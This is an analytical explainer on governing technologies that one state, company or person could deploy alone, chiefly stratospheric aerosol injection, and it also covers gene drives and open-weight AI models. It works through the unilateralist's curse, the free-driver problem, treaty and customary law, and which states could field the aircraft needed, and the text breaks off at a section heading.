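# Governing new technologies that one state, company or person could deploy alone

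## What unilateral deployment is and why it crosses borders

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. The most studied version, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread fine reflecting particles in the upper atmosphere, much as a large volcanic eruption does. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, an explainer from an information service on the subject, considers what would happen if the United States announced that it had begun such a programme at full scale without first telling any other government. Other governments would probably see this as illegitimate. They could respond with trade sanctions, diplomatic isolation or even military strikes, and some might start their own programmes because they wanted more cooling than the United States had chosen. The US programme would also change the climate in countries such as India and Nigeria, whether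 or not their governments wanted it to.

Unilateral deployment occurs when one actor uses a technology with cross-border effects without the agreement of the others affected. If one actor cooled the atmosphere, for example, other countries could not opt out. A government that licenses a risky medicine for its own citizens also acts alone, but its neighbours can choose not to license it.

Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, use a narrower definition, counting only actors that could go ahead without much help and against substantial opposition, which very few states could do. A broader definition, which requires only that the actor lacks others' agreement, covers many more cases, including a start-up that acts before anyone has noticed enough to object. It is more useful for policy because the harm to a neighbour does not depend on whether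 the neighbour found out in time. A small group of states that acts without the rest raises nearly the same problem.

### Three technologies

Solar geoengineering could lower global temperatures within months, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), a set of scenarios from a European think tank. Aircraft would release particles that winds would carry far away, so no deployer could confine the effects to one country. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) warns that injecting particles only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, could cause large changes in tropical rainfall. If a deployer stopped, the climate would return to roughly its untreated state in one to two decades. If the programme had been masking a lot of warming, that warming would then arrive too fast for many ecosystems to adapt.

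Engineered organisms can spread across borders on their own. A single infected traveller can carry a pathogen into another country. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, describe how Australian researchers modified mousepox, a virus that does not normally kill mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60 per cent, even in mice immune to the original. Another team later raised the rate to 100 per cent, but also found treatments. Gene drives spread more slowly. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of a parent's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half or so, which means that a modest release of mosquitoes could in principle alter or suppress a wild population in every country where it breeds. Nobody could retrieve the mosquitoes once they were released. Biologists have proposed releasing a second gene drive to counteract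 a faulty one, but that release would be just as hard to undo, and it would leave engineered DNA in the wild.

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, copy and run because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Publication makes the model available worldwide at once. The developer can delete the original file the next day but not other people's copies, and users can remove many of the safeguards by further training. Unlike an aerosol programme, the release does not itself change anyone's surroundings. Any harm or benefit comes from what later users do with their copies, and many of the benefits go to researchers and small firms that could never have built the model. This makes an open release harder to judge than an aerosol programme, and makes it easier for the developer to go ahead without feeling that it has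 done something to other people.

Commercial pressure also varies between technologies. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that leaving geoengineering unused is feasible and perhaps the default for now, whereas in other fields short-term benefits give people strong reasons to continue.

### Research, possession, spread and deployment

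Deployment, meaning use in the open world, is the last of four stages. The first is research, which produces knowledge, such as a computer model of aerosols or a study of caged mosquitoes. The second is possession, or having working means of deployment, such as a fleet of suitable aircraft. The third is spread, in which others acquire those means through sale, theft, publication or copying.

A rule that suits one stage of work on a technology can be absurd at another, so the Centre for Future Generations treats research, technology development and use as "different acts". The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report on diplomacy and governance by mostly Oxford-based researchers, says a legal regime for computer modelling would be overkill, but some outdoor tests may need international rules because they could harm other countries.

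The steps towards deploying solar geoengineering would be spread over years. SRM360's *SRM & Security* (2026) compares preparing a large aerosol programme to enriching uranium for a bomb, which also takes years. Outsiders could watch the preparations and, if necessary, interrupt them. Horton and colleagues note that no existing aircraft can carry enough material high enough, so no state can yet produce large and rapid cooling.

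For some technologies, the steps toward deployment are hard to separate. A field trial of a gene drive designed to spread without limit becomes a deployment as soon as a few insects leave the test site. When a developer publishes an AI model's parameters, thousands of people may have copies the same afternoon, and no inspector can tell which of them will study the model and which will misuse it.

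The spread of a technology can sometimes help. The Global Priorities Project argues that an aerosol programme would be less likely to halt suddenly if many countries were able to keep it running, but concedes that agreement becomes harder as the number of capable parties grows.

### Who acts, and why

Actors differ in whether they act for a government and whether they mean harm. A non-state actor is a person, company or group that does not act for a government.

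| | Well-meaning | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | A government that injects aerosols to spare its people lethal heat | The Soviet Union, which built biological weapons in secret after joining the treaty that bans them |
| **Non-state actor** | Make Sunsets, a US start-up that releases balloons to cool the planet | Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 |

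The government fighting heat is the only hypothetical example, though the Soviet programme is more an example of possessing a technology than of using it. Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" based on its balloon flights, according to *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, a briefing by the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor. In Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, the company's co-founder, Luke Iseman, defends acting alone by arguing that nobody asked him whether he wanted runaway climate change and that "we shouldn’t have to ask permission to try to fix it".

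Many people would share that motive. When many well-meaning actors could each take a step, the one who judges it most favourably tends to take it on everyone's behalf, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. The remedy still depends on the motive. Evidence, criticism or a better offer may dissuade someone like Iseman, but against a sect that wants mass death, governments have to rely on surveillance, policing and denying it materials.

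The distinction between the two columns is unclear for states. In *Planetary Power*, a study for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Lazard (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly appear to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. That motive is not philanthropic, but it need not include a wish to hurt anyone.

A rogue actor is a state, company or person that deploys a technology despite known objections or rules, whether its motives are good or bad. This definition is broader than common usage, in which "rogue" has often suggested bad motives. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Are we at risk from rogue geoengineering?* (2013) described a hypothetical "rogue state or individual" hijacking geoengineering technology. Writers on AI also use "rogue" for a system that escapes its operators' control, a separate problem that this definition does not cover.

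### How international rules come to bind

No world legislature can forbid any of this. International law rests largely on the consent of states, and treaties show that most clearly.

Governments negotiate the text of a treaty. A government that signs it endorses the text and agrees not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the terms usually do not bind the state until it ratifies the treaty. Ratification is a formal acceptance that follows whatever approval the country's constitution requires. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favour. The treaty enters into force once enough states have accepted it, and it binds only those states, which are called its parties. Many treaties let a party leave after giving notice.

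The gap between signing and ratifying has consequences. Some campaigners want the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty of 1992, to take the lead in governing geoengineering. The United States signed it in 1993 and never ratified, so the convention does not bind the country in the opening example. (The Global Priorities Project calls the United States a non-signatory, which is wrong in the detail and right about the problem.)

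According to the same report, all agreements are voluntary because any state may stay out, so the temptation to free ride is strong. The report also contains the best counterexample, the Montreal Protocol, which controls the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nearly every state ratified it, and states largely kept to it without any central enforcer. But the Protocol also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

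Customary law can bind states that have signed nothing. It arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe that the law requires it, and it binds all states except, in principle, those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. The customary rule that matters most for unilateral deployment is due diligence, a state's legal duty to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its control from seriously harming other states. It comes partly from an arbitration that ended in 1941, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged farmland in Washington State. The duty concerns conduct, so a government that regulated with care may have broken no rule even if harm followed. Solar geoengineering has no treaty designed for it, but the duty still applies, so the Global Priorities Project goes too far in stating that international law "places no control" on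 it.

Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and codes that carry political weight but are not legally binding. The Oxford Principles for geoengineering, drawn up by Steve Rayner and colleagues, are a typical example. They call for regulation of geoengineering as a public good, public participation in decisions, publication of research results, independent assessment of impacts, and governance before deployment. A scientist can ignore them without breaking the law, but a scientific body can adopt or revise such a code without waiting for parliaments, and the code applies directly to researchers. Treaties and customary international law apply mostly to states, and they bind a firm like Make Sunsets only when a government turns them into national law.

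### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments have to decide when to write rules for a new technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is difficult. While a technology is young, people can control it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

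If governments wrote rules for deploying solar geoengineering now, they would have to guess about equipment that nobody has built, and the rules might fit it badly. If they confine themselves to research, they may face a real deployment with nothing prepared. The Global Priorities Project discusses this problem as the "technology control dilemma". In its report, the Project takes no position on whether deployment rules are due yet. It suggests that informal but explicit agreements among researchers may work better for now because they are easier to adapt.

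A lone deployer makes the dilemma worse. Cars and power stations became entrenched gradually, so governments had years to react, but one person can end the early period in a day by releasing an insect or a file. People may still not understand the effects after deployment. The Royal Society cautions that natural swings in the climate could delay confident detection of solar geoengineering's effect on surface temperatures for decades, and by then a programme might be masking so much warming that stopping it would be dangerous.

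Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct once they learn more. A small aerosol test meets that standard, but releasing a gene drive built to spread without limit or publishing a model's parameters does not. Before publishing the parameters, a developer can offer the model through its own servers, where it can still cut off access.

### From the 2014 brief to the 2017 report

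People already feared that one country might alter the climate when the Future of Humanity Institute published *Unprecedented Technological Risks* in 2014. This policy brief for governments, written by the Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord among others, argued that several technologies share the problem and that policymakers should treat them as a class. It covered synthetic biology, geoengineering, artificial intelligence and distributed manufacturing (production without central factories).

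The brief's main argument was a comparison with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, rare materials that governments can guard. The new technologies would have no such bottleneck once developed, so small states or even terrorist groups might use them. In the brief's geoengineering scenario, a single country or a "sub-state actor" goes ahead alone as warming worsens.

One estimate puts the expected loss from a technological catastrophe at $200 billion a year. World output of $70 trillion a year, with no growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent, has a present value of more than $2,000 trillion. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 had put the chance of such a catastrophe within a century above 10 per cent, or roughly 0.1 per cent a year. If a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of the value, the expected annual loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × $2,000 trillion, or $200 billion.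 The weakest input is the 10 per cent figure, which records the opinions of people who had chosen to attend a conference on global risks. The expected loss changes in direct proportion to it.

Parts of the brief are dated. It doesn't cover gene drives or open-weight models, and the main political risk it described for AI was that one country or group would gain a decisive lead over all the others. Freely copied models raise the opposite worry, that too many people hold the technology. Beckstead and Ord, who co-wrote the brief, carried its argument into the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser later that year. In the same report, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that even a wealthy individual could in principle decide to deploy geoengineering, because powerful technologies "put more power into fewer hands". Later work on aircraft and costs has made deployment by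 an individual look much less likely, at least for cooling on a planetary scale.

By 2017 the emphasis had moved to diplomacy. The Global Priorities Project, with money from Finland's foreign ministry, gathered more than 100 proposals at workshops in Oxford and Helsinki and chose three: develop governance for solar geoengineering research, rehearse the international response to a severe engineered pandemic, and build international support for reducing existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The third included the idea of a United Nations office for this purpose, and the political scientist Robert Trager has since called for related standing bodies. The project listed AI among the dangers but made no separate recommendation about it. It deliberately started small on geoengineering. It wrote that outdoor research was unlikely to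 threaten humanity, but that governing this research would begin a process that made adequate rules for deployment more likely later.

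## Why the most optimistic actor decides for everyone

Suppose twenty countries are each able to cool the planet with sulphate aerosols, and each studies the question honestly, with the whole world's interests in mind. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs, goes ahead, and lowers the average temperature by almost a degree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this scenario to show how a group of well-meaning actors can end up doing something that nearly all of them think is a mistake. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased, because when any one of them can act for all, the outcome depends on the highest estimate in the group, which is usually too high.

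The same effect occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Bidders guess what an item is worth and the highest guess wins, so the winner has often overpaid even if the bidders were right on average. The winning bidder pays for his own mistake, but in other cases the loss falls mostly on other people. When Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits in 1859, he reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits ruined large areas of farmland, and other farmers bore most of the loss.

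### How the chance of a mistake grows

Let V be the true value of an initiative to the world, positive if it would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. None of the N actors knows V. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. When V is negative, an actor therefore goes ahead only if its error is larger than −V.

Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. A single actor holds back with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that at least one of them acts wrongly is

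1 − F(−V)^N.

If V = −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one), the initiative is bad by one standard deviation of error, and F(1) is 0.841.

| Actors able to act | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

The chance that at least one actor goes ahead with an initiative rises towards certainty as the number of actors grows. The only exception is when errors in judging the initiative have an upper limit and it is so bad that even the largest error could not make it look good.

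The size of the harm matters only relative to the size of the actors' errors. With twenty actors, the chance of a mistake falls from 97 per cent at V = −1 to 37 per cent at V = −2 and about 3 per cent at V = −3. The curse therefore mostly concerns initiatives that are bad but not obviously so. Good evidence weakens it by reducing errors, which tend to be largest for new technologies. At V = −1, research that halved everyone's typical error would reduce the chance of a mistake as much as a move to V = −2.

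A good initiative, by contrast, will almost always go ahead when several actors could each carry it out. If V is +1 and four actors could proceed, the initiative is missed only if all four misjudge it, which happens less than once in a thousand times. Adding more actors makes almost no difference, because one of the four would almost always have gone ahead anyway.

If people generally overestimate dangers, the curse could be useful because it would push the group back towards acting. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas discuss this possibility in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, but suspect that such cases are rare. Even when people tend to be pessimistic, a large enough group will usually include someone who is too hopeful.

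### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who want to serve the common good. Under this principle, anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to follow it.

The most natural remedy is deliberation, in which actors share their data and reasoning and try to agree. This works when they disagree because each lacks information the others have. It fails when they cannot find each other, and it is hazardous when the information itself is dangerous. For example, a laboratory that had accidentally made an airborne form of HIV could not consult every virologist about whether to publish, because the consultation would spread the secret. People also continue to disagree after reading the same evidence.

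An actor can correct for its own optimism without communicating with the others. Its decision matters only if everyone else has decided not to act, because otherwise the initiative will happen anyway. It should therefore assume that its own estimate of the initiative's value is the highest, and ask how good the initiative is likely to be if that is so. A careful bidder at an auction reasons the same way and bids less than the item seems to be worth.

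Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the correction should be in a simple case. V itself comes from a standard normal distribution, the errors do too, and all the actors know this and use the same threshold T. The best threshold maximises

∫ V · φ(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV,

where φ(V) is the probability density of V and the bracket is the chance that at least one estimate exceeds T. A lone actor should proceed on any positive estimate, so T is 0. With two actors T is 0.54, and with four it is 1. If four actors adopt a threshold of 1, the chance that one of them launches the V = −1 initiative drops from 49.9 per cent to about 9 per cent. The price is that an initiative worth +1 now goes ahead 94 per cent of the time, where before it was almost certain.

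Few people could apply this in practice. They would need to know how many others could act and how wrong their own estimates tend to be, and they would have to express the value of something like a gene drive as a single number. It is more useful as a habit of mind. Someone who finds that every competent peer has considered an idea and decided not to act on it should treat that as evidence against acting.

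The remaining way is deference, in which an actor keeps its opinion but lets somebody else decide. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". The actor might obey existing laws and customs, or accept a majority vote among those able to act. If no vote is possible, it can guess how one would go and follow that. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because someone picked for an irrelevant reason is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. American microbiologists used a more sensible form of deference in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines the following February.

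For five actors and the same errors as before, the rules compare like this:

| Who decides | Bad initiative (V = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One actor chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| The average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does almost as well as pooling every estimate, and it is far easier to organise. Deciding who may vote is harder. If only capable actors vote, millions of people who would live with the result have no say. Capable actors also tend to favour the technology, because a country that thought it a terrible idea may never have built the equipment. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote, though they note that outsiders may lack the information needed to judge. National law does not solve the problem either,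 because if each scientist obeys his own government, the curse applies to governments and the most permissive one decides for the world.

### When one actor can block

The bottom row of the table shows the opposite problem. When every actor must agree, a bad initiative almost never goes ahead, but somebody blocks a good one 58 per cent of the time, because the outcome depends on the lowest estimate in the group. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their main example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Treaty talks that require consensus have the same weakness. A well-meaning veto-holder should also correct its estimate, by asking how bad a proposal is likely to be given that everyone else has approved it.

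So giving more actors a veto is not a simple remedy for lone deployment. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) study panels of AI models that vote to accept or reject a proposal. They prove that the best voting threshold rises or stays the same as accepting a bad proposal becomes more harmful. Their result also applies to human committees with the same kinds of error. It favours strict rules for a gene drive that nobody could recall, because a committee can reconsider a rejected proposal the next year. But if the gene drive would have suppressed mosquitoes that carry malaria, people die during the delay.

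### Shared errors

The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that the actors' errors are independent. Twenty governments considering solar geoengineering would rely on many of the same climate models and read the same assessments, so a flaw in those would mislead all of them.

Li and Hai split each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part unique to that judge. The correlation ρ measures the size of the shared part. Applied to twenty actors and V = −1, their formula gives a 97 per cent chance of a mistake when ρ is 0, about 85 per cent when it is 0.2 and about 65 per cent when it is 0.5. When errors match perfectly, the chance is 16 per cent, because the twenty behave like one actor.

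Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). At those levels the chance is still roughly 80 to 90 per cent, so the curse still applies, though less strongly. The paper itself found an average correlation of 0.77 between three AI models on 568 forecasting questions. If governments all took advice from such models, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent because fewer would make mistakes alone, but they would make more mistakes together.

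Shared errors also make majority voting less reliable. When errors are independent, a majority vote with enough voters is almost never wrong, but with a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of voters would approve the V = −1 initiative about 8 per cent of the time, because a vote cannot remove a mistake that all the voters share. Independent research teams are therefore worth funding, even if they seem to duplicate each other's work.

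### The free driver

The actors so far have wanted the same thing and disagreed about the facts. The economist Martin Weitzman studied the opposite case in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), where each country knows what level of cooling suits it, but countries want different levels because their climates differ. He assumes that cooling costs nothing and that nobody can undo it.

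If three countries want 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 degrees of cooling, the one that wants the most can keep adding cooling until the total reaches 1.0, and the others have no way to remove any. That country sets the level for everyone. It is called a free driver, a play on "free rider", which means someone who leaves others to pay for something everyone enjoys. The world cuts emissions too little because cuts are expensive and countries free ride on each other's efforts, but it may get too much cooling because cooling is cheap.

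Suppose each country's loss is the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. At 1.0 degrees of cooling, the total loss is 0.8² + 0.5² + 0² = 0.89. At the average of the three preferences, about 0.57 degrees, the total is 0.33. With no cooling it is 1.29, so on these figures a successful ban would be worse than letting the free driver decide.

That conclusion depends heavily on how losses grow as cooling departs from the level each country prefers. Weitzman made losses proportional to the size of the departure, not its square, and proposed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that a degree too much cooling should count three times as heavily as a degree too little. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the three countries lose a total of 0.98 under the free driver's choice, more than twice the 0.43 they lose if cooling is banned. The best level is 0.2 degrees of cooling, with a total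 loss of 0.28. Anyone who compares a lone programme with no programme has to specify how much worse overcooling would be than undercooling, which nobody has measured.

Weitzman showed that, under his assumptions, a vote could find the best level of cooling. If overcooling has a weight of 3/4, raising the level should require three-quarters of the votes, and one-quarter should be enough to lower it. In the example, with equal populations, two of the three countries would like more than 0.2 degrees, but two-thirds of the vote is not enough to raise the level. The proof requires every country to weigh overcooling against undercooling in the same way, which he admits is a very strong assumption.

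The free-driver problem needs different remedies from the unilateralist's curse. Sharing evidence can correct an overly optimistic actor, but if the country that wants the most cooling is right about its own interests, better evidence will only confirm its choice. Other governments would have to offer it something, such as help with adapting to heat, or make cooling more expensive for it.

### What happens when cooling costs something or others can undo it

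Weitzman cited an estimate of about $8 billion a year for offsetting this century's warming and thought that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could manage it. Probably far fewer could. Besides paying for aircraft, a government acting alone could face sanctions and military strikes, according to SRM360, and these would be very damaging for most governments. India, for example, would think hard before altering China's weather without its consent.

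*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2018) adds costs to the model. Each country's loss rises with the square of the gap from its preferred temperature, and its costs rise with the square of the cooling it supplies. If the squared gap counts four times as much as the squared cooling, a country that wants 1.0 degree of cooling and acts alone would stop at 0.8, because going further would cost more than it was worth. A neighbour that wanted 0.5 would get 0.3 too much, so there is still free driving, though less of it. Countries with similar preferences free ride instead. If the neighbour wanted 0.9, both would contribute, but each would rely partly on the other, and the total would be 0.84, less than either wants.

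The assumption that nobody can undo the cooling may also be wrong. An opponent might inject a base to neutralise the sulphate, or release a warming gas. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) concludes that methane could cancel a moderate cooling programme. If the neighbour that wanted 0.5 degrees of cooling could warm the planet as cheaply as the first country could cool it, the first would cool by 1.33 degrees and the neighbour would warm by 0.67, for a net cooling of 0.67 degrees. That is close to a compromise, but reaching it would cost both countries so much that they would be worse off than if the free driver had acted unopposed.

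Heyen and colleagues call this a climate clash. They find that the prospect of a clash can also lead countries to agree beforehand, either on a shared level of cooling or on a moratorium, and that the result depends mainly on how far apart their preferences are. If warming is doing enough damage, a moratorium can leave the world worse off than a free driver would. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) gives more reason for hope about cooperation. In its worked example, countries spend three units of effort against each other to shift the temperature by a third of a unit, so all of them would gain from a deal.

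In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested these predictions with people playing for money. Each group had six two-person teams, which chose how much effort to contribute to a common total. Two teams earned most if the total was 2, two if it was 6 and two if it was 10. The instructions did not mention the climate. A total of 6 was best for the group, but theory predicted 10. The average total was 9.8, with 86 per cent contributed by the two teams that earned most at 10. The groups still earned 82 per cent of the maximum possible.

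When the researchers let teams undo each other's efforts, the average total was almost exactly 6, but earnings fell to 34 per cent of the maximum, half of what theory had predicted. The teams could not anticipate one another, so the total was zero or less in about 23 per cent of rounds and 15 or more in about 16 per cent. The ability to fight back did much more damage than the free driver had. The teams had no diplomats and no trade to lose, so these percentages are a poor guide to how real governments would behave. Still, the experiment is a reason not to develop countermeasures as a deterrent on the assumption that everyone will stay calm.

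Other governments may also respond before anyone deploys. According to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a study of financial markets, a believable threat from a vulnerable country could induce others to organise a joint programme first. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues find that countries which would suffer badly from the free driver's choice have an extra reason to cut emissions, because the free driver would deploy less in a cooler world. Countries that would suffer little harm may cut less. A partial agreement might remove much of the problem. In preliminary modelling from *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, by Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues, some coalitions of no more than four countries came close to the best global outcome, especially those centred near the equator.

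### Actors who mean harm

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants the common good. For an actor that wants to hurt people, convincing evidence that a technology would do far more harm than good is a reason to deploy it. Deliberation cannot dissuade such an actor and may give it information it needs to cause harm.

If nineteen of twenty actors are well-meaning and perfectly restrained, but the last is malicious and has a 10 per cent chance of using a dangerous technology, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. Only policing and restricting access to materials can reduce that risk, because the other nineteen are already as cautious as they can be. Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis considers the extreme case, in which some future invention gives almost anyone the power to cause a disaster.

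A defiant actor need not be malicious. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that four of five countries agree to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the outcome. The researchers think excluding the fifth from the vote may be fair and might encourage others to commit to obeying the result, but exclusion would not stop the fifth country.

Misuse often involves both a well-meaning actor and a malicious one. A scientist may publish a method for making a virus airborne in the hope of helping vaccine research, and a terrorist may then use it. A developer that releases an open-weight model runs the same risk. Any estimate of the value of publishing therefore has to include the harm the worst user would do, and the most optimistic publisher is the most likely to have underestimated that harm.

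Fear of a malicious rival can also drive a well-meaning person to act. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped to start the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. The chance that someone worse will act first is also an estimate, and the people who act on it tend to be those who have overestimated it.

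### Whether lone action is mostly good

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most of life. Institutions already correct for optimists. A chemist who passes along a doubtful malaria drug does little harm, because years of trials will follow. Markets depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. He also thinks it unlikely that a single city would start a global geoengineering project, since states usually handle such matters through long negotiations.

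He sees three situations in which the curse still applies: small chances of extreme harm, fields with weak regulation, and new technologies. His example of the first is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The researchers relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary laboratory work. These limits narrow the argument but do not weaken it for solar geoengineering, gene drives and open-weight models, which each meet at least two of his conditions. The long negotiations he relies on have not yet produced a treaty on solar geoengineering, and no later round of trials can catch a mistake in an open-weight model.

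*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* (Hornbein, 2020) objects more broadly that the principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. People who defy the majority already face lost funding, lawsuits or prison, and loyalty to friends also discourages them. The essay's examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands.

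Bostrom and colleagues concede that following the principle might not have improved history. In the 2013 version they called it "embarrassing" that their rule seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggest in reply that people remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, which is plausible but hard to test. They also suggest that centuries of separate decisions to pursue science amounted to one large gamble, and that humanity may have been lucky that it turned out well, but this argument could excuse almost any record. Their best reply is that older societies were far too deferential, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so there may no longer be enough deference to offset the curse.

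People who act alone still face penalties in some fields but not in others. A government employee who leaks secrets risks prison, while the founders of Make Sunsets found customers and publicity by releasing their balloons. Hornbein's heroes also differ from the actors in the model. Tubman and Schindler opposed people who were not pursuing the common good, so those people's disapproval was no evidence that the rescues were a mistake. Semmelweis proposed something any hospital could try and then stop, and none of them made an irreversible choice for the whole world.

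Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is a harder case, since most officials with access to the papers presumably thought he should not leak them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the relevant vote might include the public, which could have favoured publication. This answer could justify the leak, but it somewhat weakens the principle, because an actor who decides whose votes count can often determine the result.

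A commenter on Hornbein's essay offered a better compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Independent opinions are valuable because they keep everyone in a group from making the same mistake, and a group can encourage them while still making irreversible decisions together.

Hornbein makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but argues that the dangers there are well understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The hydrogen bomb is a counterexample. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it in 1979. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake, but if it was, the magazine could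 not undo it.

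## Assessing who could deploy alone and what harm would follow

The more actors can deploy a technology alone, the more likely it is that one of them will do so by mistake. Counting those actors for a particular technology takes four steps:

1. List what a deployment needs, including materials, equipment, skills, money and places to work from.
2. Find out who has those things or could get them within a few years.
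3. Ask which of these actors could keep going if other governments tried to stop them.
4. Estimate the harm, including what would happen if the deployer ran the programme badly or stopped suddenly.

The third step matters most for technologies that need constant renewal. Sulphur particles fall out of the stratosphere within about two years, according to *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026), an article from CSEi, a research initiative at the University of Chicago. A country that wanted lasting cooling would have to keep flying up new particles for as long as the warming continued, which would give its opponents decades to stop it. Someone releasing a gene drive or publishing an AI model would need to avoid interference for only a day.

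### What a fast, planet-wide programme needs

Horton and colleagues made this kind of assessment for stratospheric aerosol injection. In their scenario, the programme makes the planet 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be. That means cooling of about 0.5°C a decade, more than twice as fast as the world is now warming. The researchers do not think such a programme would be sensible, but they chose the scenario because influential commentators have discussed very similar ones.

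The deployer would have to release between one and ten million tonnes of sulphur a year over the tropics and subtropics. Sulphur is cheap and available almost everywhere, so the main obstacle is lifting it high enough. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* explains that the particles have to reach about 20 kilometres, while most aircraft cannot fly above about 13 kilometres. A deployer would therefore need just under a hundred to several hundred new aircraft, with engines that keep burning in very thin air.

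Few companies could design such aircraft or engines. Horton and colleagues find the leading manufacturers in ten states: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. They rule out a billionaire acting independently, because aerospace companies depend too heavily on their home governments for money and orders to build the fleet against those governments' wishes.

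Fewer than ten countries may be able to deploy alone. On the researchers' list, only the United States, France, Germany, Russia and China have leading makers of both airframes and engines. Canada, India and Brazil lack a leading engine maker, and the United Kingdom and Japan lack a leading airframe maker. These five would have to develop what they lack or buy it abroad, and a foreign supplier's government could block the sale.

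The fleet would also need airfields in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, because particles released at the heights these aircraft could reach tend to stay in the hemisphere where they started. *Impacts of hemispheric solar geoengineering on tropical cyclone frequency* simulated the same release of sulphur dioxide at various heights and latitudes in the north. The particles spread evenly between the hemispheres only if the release was at 23 to 28 kilometres, over the equator or 15 degrees north. Most of the particles from releases at 16 to 23 kilometres stayed in the north.

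Six of the ten states have suitable access: the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Russia, China and Brazil. Russia's access depends on the future of its airbase in Syria and its mercenaries in Africa, and China's depends on the infrastructure it has financed abroad. India may be close enough to the equator to deploy from its own territory. Germany, Japan and Canada would have to find host countries. Horton and colleagues seem to underestimate this obstacle by treating it as a minor extra hurdle. A host government under pressure can close an airfield in a day, much faster than anyone could shut down a rival's aircraft industry.

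### Why only two states could persist

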